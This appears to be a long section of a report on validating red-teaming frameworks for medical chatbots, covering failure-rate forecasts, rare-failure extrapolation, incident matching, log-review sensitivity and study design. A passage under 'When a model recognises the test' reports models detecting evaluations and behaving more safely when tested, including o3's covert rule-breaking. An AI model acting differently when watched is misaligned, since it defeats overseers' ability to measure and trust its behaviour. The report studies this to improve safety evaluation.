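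OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error across releases of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors around ten times larger. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as in how the model's tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

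Because the study's registrations are public, readers can see when the team made its forecasts and what it later changed. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, which the team made after the release but without having seen the outcomes. The first set, the only truly prospective one, didn't reliably beat either the challenging prompts (p = 0.13) or the previous model's rates (p = 0.64). The team later found two mistakes in its comparison figures, and correcting both made the simulation look less impressive.

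Another weakness is that the same kind of judge produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses a type of harmful reply, it does so both times, and the forecast still looks accurate. False alarms matter even more at such low rates. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 27,000 would produce a rate of 3.7 cases of unsafe self-harm advice per 100,000 even if there were none. In a clinical study, clinicians would have to check the judge's labels before anyone treated the observed rate as fact.

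### Why ranking a few systems proves little

Suppose a team scores ten chatbots and finds a correlation of 0.6 between their scores and their failure rates in use. That sounds respectable. To find the uncertainty, statisticians convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

With r = 0.6 and n = 10, z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.378. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.05 to 1.43, which corresponds to a correlation between about −0.05 and 0.89, so the framework's scores might predict behaviour very well or not at all. With 50 chatbots the interval for the correlation would be 0.39 to 0.75, but few hospitals could find that many to compare.

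Predicting failure rates by category can show where a framework is wrong using just one chatbot, which a ranking of systems can't do. Suppose the framework predicts that a chatbot will miss an emergency in 0.2% of conversations and give wrong advice about medicines in 1%. In 10,000 real conversations, that means 20 missed emergencies and 100 medication errors. If clinicians find 22 missed emergencies and 300 medication errors, the framework was about right on emergencies but too low on medication errors by a factor of three. Chance can't explain the second gap, since the 95% interval for a count of 300 is roughly 267 to 336.

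Pooling all the categories into one correlation hides the results for individual categories and can make the framework look more accurate than it is. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates over 60 combinations of category and release, but much of that arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates. A validation study should therefore name a simple baseline when it registers its predictions, and report how often the framework beats that baseline.

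A comparison of a few systems can also be informative if the same pattern repeats across categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared five OpenAI models. Within each category, they ranked the models by failure rate on WildChat and by failure rate in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. With only five models, that correlation would be almost no evidence in a single category, but an average that high over 18 categories is very unlikely to be chance.

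This result matters to hospitals and outside auditors, who can't see a developer's private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat's public conversations were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to decide whether a failure rate is acceptable. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours tied to tools and multi-step tasks, which are rare in those older conversations. Forecasts for a clinical assistant that books appointments or reads records would probably have the same problem.

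### Forecasting rare failures

OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A dangerous dosing error could be rarer than that and still reach several patients a week in a busy service.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to extrapolate from small samples. Each question has some probability, p, of drawing a dangerous answer, even if the first reply is fine. The team estimates p for every question in a test set. The highest values of p rise as the number of questions grows, and −ln p for these riskiest questions tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase.

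Suppose the riskiest of 10 questions gets a dangerous answer 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest of 100 gets one 0.1% of the time. If p is the probability of a dangerous answer, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 for each of the three further tenfold increases gives 2.91 for the riskiest of 100,000 questions, or a probability of about 5%. The riskiest question in a test set of a few hundred would be far less likely to get a dangerous answer.

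Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts of the chance that at least one answer would be harmful were less accurate, typically off by a factor of 20 when based on 1,000 questions. These margins are wide, but a test of 1,000 questions that finds no harmful answers does not, on its own, show how likely the riskiest question in 90,000 is to produce one.

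*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of estimating p for one question when dangerous answers are too rare to sample. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives such answers more often. They weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital buying a commercial chatbot won't have.

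Both methods still need realistic scenarios. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and they didn't study what happens when the sources differ. If the test uses questions that only clinicians would ask, its forecast may be far too low or too high for frightened relatives.

### When a model recognises the test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves better when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and decide whether each was a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It usually recognised a test by its format, such as an exam-style question. None of these tests was clinical, but a triage case that must be answered with a letter from A to D looks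 much the same.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's answers. OpenAI reports that this has already happened in some tests of whether models behave as intended. In one case, OpenAI trained its model o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception. Covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the share of cases in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI accepts that this increase may have confounded the results. Nobody knows how much of the fall in rule-breaking would carry over to real use.

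Most of this evidence relies on what models write in their reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for deception and cheating, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. These figures would not include cases where the model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

A clinical team could measure more directly whether a chatbot behaves differently under test by running each of 200 scenarios twice, once with a sentence that identifies it as a safety evaluation and once with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the chatbot fails 4% of the time with the first and 9% with the second, it behaves more safely when told it is being tested, and the framework's ordinary scores are probably too favourable. The rest of the prompt needs to stay the same, because the ChatGPT Health re-test showed that changing the answer format alone can shift the failure rate.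 If the two rates match, the team should check whether the chatbot treated both versions as tests.

### Faults repaired before release

When developers fix the faults that red teaming finds, outcomes after release understate how accurate the red teaming was. Suppose a framework finds 20 real faults in a chatbot. The developer fixes 15 before release, and the other 5 cause trouble with patients. A simple comparison of findings with outcomes would count 5 correct predictions and 15 false alarms, a success rate of 25%, even though all 20 faults were real and the 15 that were fixed are the framework's main achievement.

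Repairs can even reverse a comparison between systems. If a framework finds 20 faults in chatbot A and 8 in chatbot B, and A's developer fixes 18 while B's fixes none, A will have 2 known faults in use and B will have 8, so A will have the better record despite its worse score.

The team can prevent the reversal by rerunning the framework on the repaired versions and using those scores for its predictions. The new scores still don't show whether the 15 faults would have mattered. To find out, someone has to expose the unrepaired version to real messages, and there are three main ways to do it.

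| Method | How it works | What it can't show | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The unrepaired version receives copies of live messages, and no patient sees its replies | How patients would have reacted | Patients' messages go to a second system, and reviewers must act if they notice someone in danger |
| Replay | The unrepaired version answers stored messages from earlier conversations | How patients would have reacted, or how the conversation would have continued | Patients need to have allowed this use of their data, and any danger comes to light too late to help |
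| Delayed repair | The developer leaves some low-risk faults in place for a fixed time | Whether serious faults cause harm | Patients meet a known fault, so the study needs independent approval, consent and a rule for stopping early |

Replay is the best starting point for most teams, because it needs no live system and exposes nobody to a bad answer. OpenAI's simulation works similarly, but uses a new model instead of an unrepaired one. Suppose the team replays 50,000 stored conversations through the unrepaired model, and clinicians confirm 12 of the 15 repaired faults in the replies. Together with the 5 that caused trouble, 17 of the 20 findings then have support from real messages. The other 3 could still affect users, because the replay shows only that each probably occurs in fewer than about 6 conversations in 100,000. Even that rate could matter if the fault is lethal.

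Replay works less well for long conversations. The patient's stored messages are replies to a different version of the chatbot, so they may no longer make sense after the first new answer. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation and found in early experiments on general traffic that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. But in a conversation about suicide, where the danger may build over twenty messages, a single replayed reply could easily miss the fault.

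Only delayed repair shows what patients do when they encounter the fault. A developer with ten trivial faults, such as outdated visiting hours or a confusing parking instruction, could fix five chosen at random now and leave the other five for a month. Without random selection, the developer would fix the worst faults first and the rest would look harmless. But patients who cope well with the wrong visiting hours may not cope with the wrong dose of insulin, and no ethics committee should let a developer leave a dosing fault in place to test this.

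## Comparing findings with real-world incidents

A hospital that can't run a prospective study can instead collect past incidents involving the AI system and check how many the framework predicted. This takes less work than reviewing live conversations for months, and incident records can include what happened to patients, which transcripts rarely show. But people recorded those incidents for their own reasons, such as to warn colleagues or sue a company, and those reasons determine which events are on record.

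### What each source records

The last column of the table concerns the denominator, which is the number of conversations, notes or patients among which the incidents occurred. Calculating an incident rate requires this number as well as the incident count.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reporting systems | Errors and near misses that staff notice and choose to report | Most errors, and nearly everything that happens to patients at home | Not in the reports, but the hospital can often count how often staff used the tool |
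| Device adverse-event reports | Injuries and malfunctions involving regulated medical devices | Most consumer chatbots, and often whether the AI contributed | No |
| Public AI incident databases | Events that reached the news or that someone submitted | Events that nobody publicised | No |
| Court filings | Detailed accounts of serious alleged harm | Harm too slight to sue over, and disputes settled privately | No |
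| Reviewed conversation logs | What the user and the chatbot wrote, whether or not anyone complained | What the user did next, and users who didn't share their data | Yes |

Hospital reports come closest to ordinary clinical work, but they contain only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. In another study they cite, spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. Errors by AI tools are also easy to miss among other reports if the form has no place to mention AI. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports that some US health systems have begun adding ways to flag AI involvement.

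ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has also opened its reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports the results of ECRI's survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) reported an error that reached a patient or affected care. The survey shows that such errors occur, but it doesn't measure what share of AI outputs are wrong.

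The clearest hospital evidence about language models concerns AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) analysed feedback that clinicians at a large US hospital system submitted about their scribe. The most significant safety problems were transcription errors about medication and treatment, though the researchers could not establish how great the risk was.

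Device reports contain much less about language models. OpenAI says in its marketing that ChatGPT Health is not a diagnostic tool, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a disclaimer alone doesn't exempt a company from FDA regulation. For now, an injury that follows a chatbot's advice has no obvious route into the FDA's device reports. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what it calls the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. Few reports about such devices could have accumulated since then.

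Even a report about a regulated device may not show what the AI did. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes FDA reports about TruDi, a surgical navigation system that uses AI. Two stroke victims have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The FDA doesn't intend the reports to determine causes, so they can't establish whether the AI contributed to the injuries.

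Public incident databases are the easiest source to search. Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) counted 295 different health-related incidents from 2012 to 2025, mostly in the US and UK. *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May, 2025) found 82 in a single repository. Both totals cover all kinds of AI, so only some of the incidents involve language models.

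Some database entries describe research findings rather than harm in real use. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classified a research finding as an "AI Incident" in OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026). The research appears to be the Oxford trial, whose participants worked through invented scenarios and were never ill. OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026) treats a study of diagnostic accuracy as direct harm to health. Matching a framework's findings to these entries would only compare one test with another. A third entry, OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), does concern real use. Kaiser Permanente clinicians in Oakland reported that their AI scribe often wrote inaccurate notes that they had to correct.

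Court filings tend to describe the most serious events, but they are one side's account. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a lawsuit against OpenAI which claims that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, led to a man's near-fatal health crisis in July 2025. The database added the entry a year later, in July 2026, so lawsuits that match a framework's findings about this year's model may not appear for a long time. Legal records also don't always involve injury. The same database describes a 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies, whose software helps write clinical notes, over claims that the company had overstated the software's accuracy.

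By late 2026, these sources held complaints about scribes, some alleged injuries and many reports of research. Searches have found no large public set of confirmed incidents for any one clinical language model, and no published study that matched a clinical red-teaming framework's findings to incidents. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents, so coverage is uneven. He thinks case reports in medical journals are probably more accurate than the public databases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, suggest handling AI incidents as health officials handle reports of disease. A rise in cases could mean that a disease is spreading or that more doctors are testing for it. For the same reason, a summary of the paper recommends pairing incident counts with data on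 how widely people use a system and what motivates them to report incidents.

### A precedent from hospital medicine

Hospitals were checking predicted failures against incident reports long before they had chatbots. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), staff map a process, such as giving an antibiotic, and list the ways each step could fail. They score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to decide which failures need attention first. A red-teaming framework has the advantage of finding failures in a working system, while FMEA relies on staff to imagine them, but the problems either method lists may not match later events.

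Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested whether two groups of seven staff would list the same failures. Both groups analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Each group listed 50 failures, but they shared only 17. Shebl calculated the overlap as 17% by dividing by the combined total of 100. The lists contained 83 different failures, so 20% is a fairer figure, close to the 21% for the two imaginary red teams in the earlier capture-recapture example. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, which means both groups missed about 64.

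The groups also gave different risk scores to all 17 failures that both had identified. One group scored running out of the drug at 16 and the other at 210, and their totals for the 17 failures were 1,165 and 4,518. No failure appeared on both groups' lists of the five most serious.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the predictions with three years of incident reports from the same two hospitals. Of 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 met the study's criteria, and the groups had foreseen 13 of those (59%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 79%). Seven of the nine unforeseen incidents were omitted doses, which staff reported more often than any other failure. The groups' 14 experienced members had anticipated wrong doses and doses given at the wrong time or rate, but not missed doses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* later reported a similar result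 in radiotherapy, where a UK centre's own analysis had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents (34%).

The groups' scores matched the incident reports no better than their lists did. The groups expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The groups mostly rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but the reporters recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the groups imagined the worst outcome, whereas the reporters knew what had happened. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores, but the coefficient they print for probability, 0.77, would be significant if it covered eight or more types of failure. It may be a p-value printed by mistake.

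Multiplying severity, probability and detection scores is a mistake in itself, because a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second. A red-teaming framework that ranks its findings by multiplying severity and likelihood ratings has the same problem.

*Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) reviews the evidence and advises against using FMEA to rank failures, but considers mapping the process as a group valuable. A red-teaming framework could similarly produce findings that are worth reading but a summary score that isn't worth much.

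### Matching incidents to findings

The team first writes down what counts as an incident. For the surgical assistant, it might be any occasion between January and June when a patient or nurse acted, or nearly acted, on the assistant's wrong or incomplete advice and the patient could have needed treatment as a result. The team also decides which versions of the assistant to include, how to combine several reports of one event, and how to handle unproven allegations. The team should leave out research studies.

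The comparison should also leave out any incident that the developers used to build the framework. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), for example, tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with adolescents, using 22 safety criteria based on previously identified harms. That is a sensible way to choose criteria, but SAFE-Teen would be bound to pass a later check of whether it covers those same harms.

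Two clinicians who haven't seen the framework's results then code each incident separately. They record what the system wrote, what prompted it, what the user did next, how serious the outcome was, and whether the AI caused the harm, contributed to it or was merely in use at the time. If they knew the framework had found a problem with blood thinners, they might be quicker to blame the assistant for an unexplained bleed. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that reports also include the product version, the clinical setting, the affected patient group, any recurrence and, where possible, a denominator. Many existing reports lack these details, so the clinicians need an "unclear" category for cause.

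Someone else then compares the coded incidents with the framework's findings, using rules the team fixed in advance. These rules can change the result. In Shebl and colleagues' study, two of the unforeseen incidents were prescriptions specifying the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. One group had listed "wrong route of administration", but as an error in giving the drug, not in prescribing it. Counting those two incidents as foreseen would raise the share of foreseen incidents from 59% to 68%.

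Grading matches makes such choices visible. *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, which traces AI incidents into companies' financial filings, distinguishes filings that discuss the incident itself from those that mention only its legal consequences or the general type of risk. For a chatbot, a full match could require the same unsafe behaviour and the same kind of trigger, and a partial match only the same behaviour. A description as broad as "gives inaccurate medical advice" would match nearly any incident, so it should count as neither. The person who reports an incident shouldn't decide whether it is new. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, some staff reported issues as new when they were already in the hospital's risk database, and a safety officer had to link them to the existing entries.

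Decoys can show whether the rules for matching findings to incidents are too loose. The team mixes the framework's findings with findings from an unrelated chatbot, and the person doing the matching doesn't know which are which. If 55% of incidents match the real findings and 45% match the decoys, most of the apparent success comes from vague wording.

Suppose the surgical assistant has 40 incidents in six months, with these results.

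| What the framework had done | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Reported the same fault | 22 |
| Tested a similar scenario but recorded no failure | 6 |
| Tested nothing similar | 12 |

Tests using the framework had revealed the faults behind 22 of the 40 incidents, or 55%. Six of the others matched an existing scenario, so the developers should check whether the judge model missed the fault or the team ran the scenario too few times. The remaining 12 matched no scenario, so the developers need to add new ones. The 55% may overstate the framework's sensitivity to all harmful faults, because incidents that people notice and report may be easier to predict than the rest.

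The team should also report how many of the framework's findings match real-world incidents. If the framework produced 50 findings and 18 matched at least one incident, the 32 without a match would not necessarily be false alarms.

### Findings with no matching incident

When staff report so little, most correct predictions will have no matching report. In the antibiotic study, the two groups listed 83 different failures. The 13 foreseen incidents could account for only a few of these, so about 70 had no report in three years. Suppose one of those 70 was a prescribing error that happened every month, or 36 times in all. If staff reported 1% of such errors, the chance that none of the 36 would appear in the database is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%.

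A finding may also have no matching incident report because the developer fixed the fault before release, because few users met the conditions that trigger it, or because a patient was harmed and nobody connected the harm with the chatbot. A missing report is therefore weak evidence against a finding unless the team knows how many people were exposed to the fault and how many of the resulting incidents would have been recorded.

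Conversation logs can supply both numbers. Suppose the framework predicts unsafe advice in 1% of conversations about blood thinners. If clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations on that subject and find no unsafe advice, the prediction is almost certainly too high, because a true rate of 1% would give that result in only about one in 20,000 such samples. The fault may still be real, since the clinicians would have shown only that it is rarer in use than the framework predicted.

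### Estimating what a log review misses

Reviewers can rarely read every conversation, so they usually screen the logs with a judge model or a keyword search and read what it flags. They also need to read some of what it doesn't flag. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 conversations. The screen flags 1,000, and clinicians confirm that 200 are real incidents. They then read 2,000 conversations chosen at random from the 99,000 unflagged ones and find 2 more incidents.

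Two in 2,000 is 0.1%, and 0.1% of 99,000 is 99. The screen therefore missed an estimated 99 incidents, and its sensitivity is:

200 / (200 + 99) ≈ 67%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only two conversations. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, which means between 12 and 357 missed incidents. The screen's sensitivity could therefore be from 36% to 94%. A hospital that counted only the 200 confirmed incidents would report a rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is probably between 0.21% and 0.56%.

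Finding no incidents in the sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations wouldn't prove that the screen catches every incident. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 2,000 of all unflagged conversations could still be incidents. That would mean about 150 missed incidents, which would put the screen's sensitivity as low as 57%.

Reading more unflagged conversations narrows the interval, but slowly. If clinicians read 10,000 and found 10 incidents, the estimate would still be 67%, with an interval of about 52% to 81%. Reading them would take 500 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers could save time by reading only the conversations that the screen nearly flagged, where misses are more likely, but the result wouldn't apply to the other unflagged conversations.

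The clinicians shouldn't know which conversations the screen flagged, since they may read an unflagged one less carefully. They will also miss some incidents, and sampling more conversations won't correct for that.

### Chatbot tests set beside real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues made the fullest comparison so far between a mental health chatbot's test results and its real conversations. They ran four published safety tests on the chatbot, Ash, and on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They then audited 20,000 Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December.

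Ash did well on the tests. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of its responses were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models. For self-harm alone the figure was 0.4%, though it rose to 10% when the tester added that the request was for a presentation. In two of the other tests, nearly every model gave a safe response nearly every time, so those tests could no longer distinguish between the models. The last test measured how directly a model answers questions about suicide, and the researchers accept that directness is not in itself a measure of safety.

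For the audit, a judge model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80, but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 3 in 800, or 0.38%. That understates how often Ash failed people at risk, because many of the 800 conversations involved no risk. Clinicians found no real risk in 264 of the 344 they read. A better estimate uses the random sample of 600 conversations that tested the judge, six of which involved real risk. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved real risk, and three failures in 200 is 1.5%. Because the sample is small, the failure rate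 could be from about 0.7% to nearly 4%, or higher if the judge missed some failures.

The random sample also contained no failures, and the researchers calculate an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. That rate covers all conversations, most of which gave Ash no chance to fail. Six conversations in the sample did involve risk, and finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in such conversations.

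The audit can't show whether the tests predicted Ash's behaviour, because the two measured different things. The tests used Ash's language model alone and mostly checked for harmful content. The audit covered the whole product, including the classifier, and checked for missing crisis resources. The researchers also had no records of real conversations with the other models, so nobody knows whether those models' worse test scores would have meant more failures in use. For its GPT-5.4 forecasts, OpenAI avoided the first problem by using the same kind of judge to look for the same behaviour before and after release.

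The three failures were all omissions, like most of the unforeseen antibiotic incidents, and a test for harmful content would have passed them. In one, a user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of the session. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. Whether that last conversation counts as an incident depends on the definition, so the team has to write the definition before reading the logs.

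## Designing the whole validation study

The order of the tests matters because each depends on the one before. A team can't check a judge model until clinicians agree on the right verdicts, and it can't interpret a missed fault until it knows how often the judge overlooks one. Suppose a hospital has written its own framework for checking an assistant that answers questions from surgical patients at home, and wants to use it to decide whether each new version can go into supervised use, in which a nurse reads the conversations the next day. The protocol below is for that decision. Another hospital could reasonably choose different thresholds, as long as it chose them beforehand.

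### Six stages, cheapest first

| Stage | What the team does | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Writes down the decision, the harms, the patients and the success criterion | Clinicians outside the team agree that the planned evidence would be enough |
| 2. Scenarios | Asks outside clinicians and former patients to check plausibility and coverage | At least 90% of scenarios could occur in use, and every empty cell in the coverage grid has a written reason |
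| 3. Human scoring | Has three clinicians independently score each of 300 conversations | The 95% interval for Krippendorff's alpha lies wholly above 0.70 |
| 4. Judge model | Runs the judge on the same 300 conversations | The judge catches at least 85% of dangerous conversations and passes at least 90% of acceptable ones |
| 5. Planted faults | Tests 60 faulty copies of the assistant and 60 clean ones | The framework finds at least 49 of the faults and raises false alarms on at most 6 clean copies |
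| 6. Real use | Registers predictions, then reviews replayed messages, supervised conversations and incidents | For each serious harm, the prediction is within a factor of three of the observed rate and closer than the previous version's rate |

These thresholds are demanding. VERA-MH's clinicians would have narrowly passed stage 3, but all four of its judge models would have failed the 85% requirement in stage 4, the best by a fraction of a percentage point. A hospital whose judges all fall short could run several and treat a conversation as dangerous if any of them flagged it, though this would cause more false alarms.

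If the framework fails a stage, the team can change it but then has to repeat that stage on new material, along with any earlier stage the change affects. For example, if the framework misses planted wound infections because the rubric has no item for them, a team that adds the item has to go back to stage 3. The team should report every round, including the failures.

No patient relies on the framework until stage 6, and even then a nurse checks the conversations. If the vendor repairs faults before release, the team also replays stored messages through the unrepaired version, so that correct findings don't look like false alarms.

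### What to fix before the first result

Before stage 2, the team gives a public registry or someone outside the hospital a dated copy of its plan, which sets out the thresholds, exclusions and analysis. Before stage 3, it adds the final scenarios, the rubric and the rest of the framework version. A description such as "the judge was a GPT model" is too vague, because companies can change the models they host. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the exact model identifier, the date of access, the prompts, the settings, any repeat runs and the rules for turning outputs into decisions.

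A team also needs to decide how to handle exclusions before it sees alpha. In one of VERA-MH's 90 conversations, the simulated user refused to play the patient. The rubric required "Not Relevant" on all five dimensions, so the raters agreed five times without judging the chatbot's safety. One such conversation makes little difference, but several could noticeably raise alpha. The team could defensibly keep these conversations or replace them.

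The analysis plan should also specify which raters the result should apply to. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, a commentary by statisticians who advised on such a study, lists this among five questions to settle before a study starts. If the hospital wants the rubric to work for any surgical nurse, it should recruit ordinary surgical nurses rather than the three specialists who wrote it. Trabilsy and colleagues name outcome measures for their validation study of PIEE but no thresholds, so readers will have no agreed standard for judging whether the result is a success.

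### Frozen rules and blind review in MedSafe-Dx

Cortico Health Technologies, which builds clinical software, recently followed much of this approach. It published its own account, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), on 1 October, before its clinical advisers had finished checking the work. MedSafe-Dx is a benchmark, not a red-teaming framework. It gives language models short summaries of synthetic patients and scores whether the models escalate serious cases and leave benign ones to routine care.

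The validation tested whether the labels "serious" and "benign" were right. Earlier labels were based largely on a fixed severity for each condition, so a patient with anaemia who had black stools and took a blood thinner counted as benign. In an audit, those labels disagreed in 37 of 142 cases with a reference based on medical literature. The company replaced that labelling method with rules that take account of each patient's symptoms.

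The company then froze the rules, set six pass criteria and drew 250 new cases. Two AI models reviewed each case without seeing its label or the rules. This first round failed three criteria, mostly because of one group of patients with benign conditions. The rules classified these patients as serious only because the dataset's diagnosis program had suggested something dangerous. The reviewers agreed in 12 of 20 cases (60%), below the required 92%. The company removed the whole group from scoring and drew another 250 cases, rather than lowering the threshold or writing a new rule to fit those 20 cases.

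The second round met five of the six criteria. The labels matched the reviewers' verdicts in 196 of 203 cases (96.6%). The failed criterion required at least 80% agreement for every rule with five or more cases. One rule, which treated possible pregnancy with faintness or breathlessness as serious, matched the reviewers' verdicts in 7 of 9 cases (78%). Both disagreements concerned young women with heavy periods, whom the reviewers would have left in routine care. As its plan required, Cortico Health Technologies dropped the rule and stopped scoring cases that it alone had made serious, but the company still reports the criterion as failed.

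Nine cases are too few to judge a rule. A rule that is right 90% of the time would fail this test about 23% of the time, and if ten such rules were each tested on nine cases, at least one would fail 92% of the time. A protocol with many small criteria should therefore state in advance what happens when some of them fail, as this one did.

Removing cases that fail also makes a benchmark easier. The final rules set aside 24% of the adult cases in the dataset's test portion. In the audit, 27.0% of models' answers to those cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% for the remaining cases. The company acknowledges that its scores therefore understate failures on complicated patients.

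The biggest weakness is the reference standard. The two reviewers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, rank second and fourth among the 20 models on MedSafe-Dx. Fable also settled their disagreements, and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, helped draft the rules. The 96.6% therefore shows that the rules match the judgement of these models, which may share the same mistakes. The company flags all three models on its leaderboard.

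Agreement between the two reviewers also rose, from a kappa of 0.552, which failed, to 0.700, which passed. They passed the second time because they answered "uncertain" less often. When both gave a definite verdict, kappa fell from 0.918 to 0.884.

### Who has to be independent

The hospital developed the framework in this example, so its staff can't do all the checking. Someone from another institution should choose the planted faults and keep the list of which copies are faulty. At least two of the three clinicians who score each conversation should work elsewhere, since VERA-MH's raters all had the same employer, which may have increased their agreement. The third can come from the hospital, because outsiders may not know which ward takes calls at night. A statistician with no stake in the result should run the team's registered analysis.

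The developers can still run the framework, train the raters and answer questions about the rubric, but they should answer in writing and send every rater the same reply. Otherwise the study may measure the effects of their private coaching. The assistant's vendor shouldn't see the scenarios or the planted faults, because it could adjust the assistant to pass.

The judge should also come from a different company than the assistant. Bentley and colleagues advise against relying only on a model, or others from its family, to judge that model's conversations, and suggest pooling the verdicts of several judges.

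### How many cases the study needs

In the VERA-MH study, 90 conversations gave an interval of about 0.055 on either side of alpha. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the sample, so narrowing the interval to 0.03 would take:

90 × (0.055 / 0.03)² ≈ 300 conversations

VERA-MH's interim results fit this rule fairly well. The interval was about 0.09 either side after 30 conversations, 0.065 after 60 and 0.055 after 90. The rule predicts 0.064 after 60 and 0.052 after 90. The extra precision takes a lot of clinician time. If three clinicians each spent 15 minutes reading every conversation, 300 conversations would take 225 hours.

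The team can't reach 300 by counting turns or ratings instead of conversations. Suppose it tests 50 conversations of ten turns each. In five of them, the assistant misunderstands the patient at the start and gives unsafe advice in every turn. The failure rate is 10% whether the team counts turns (50 of 500) or conversations (5 of 50), but the 95% interval is about 8% to 13% for turns and 3% to 22% for conversations. The wider interval is correct because all 50 unsafe turns came from five independent mistakes.

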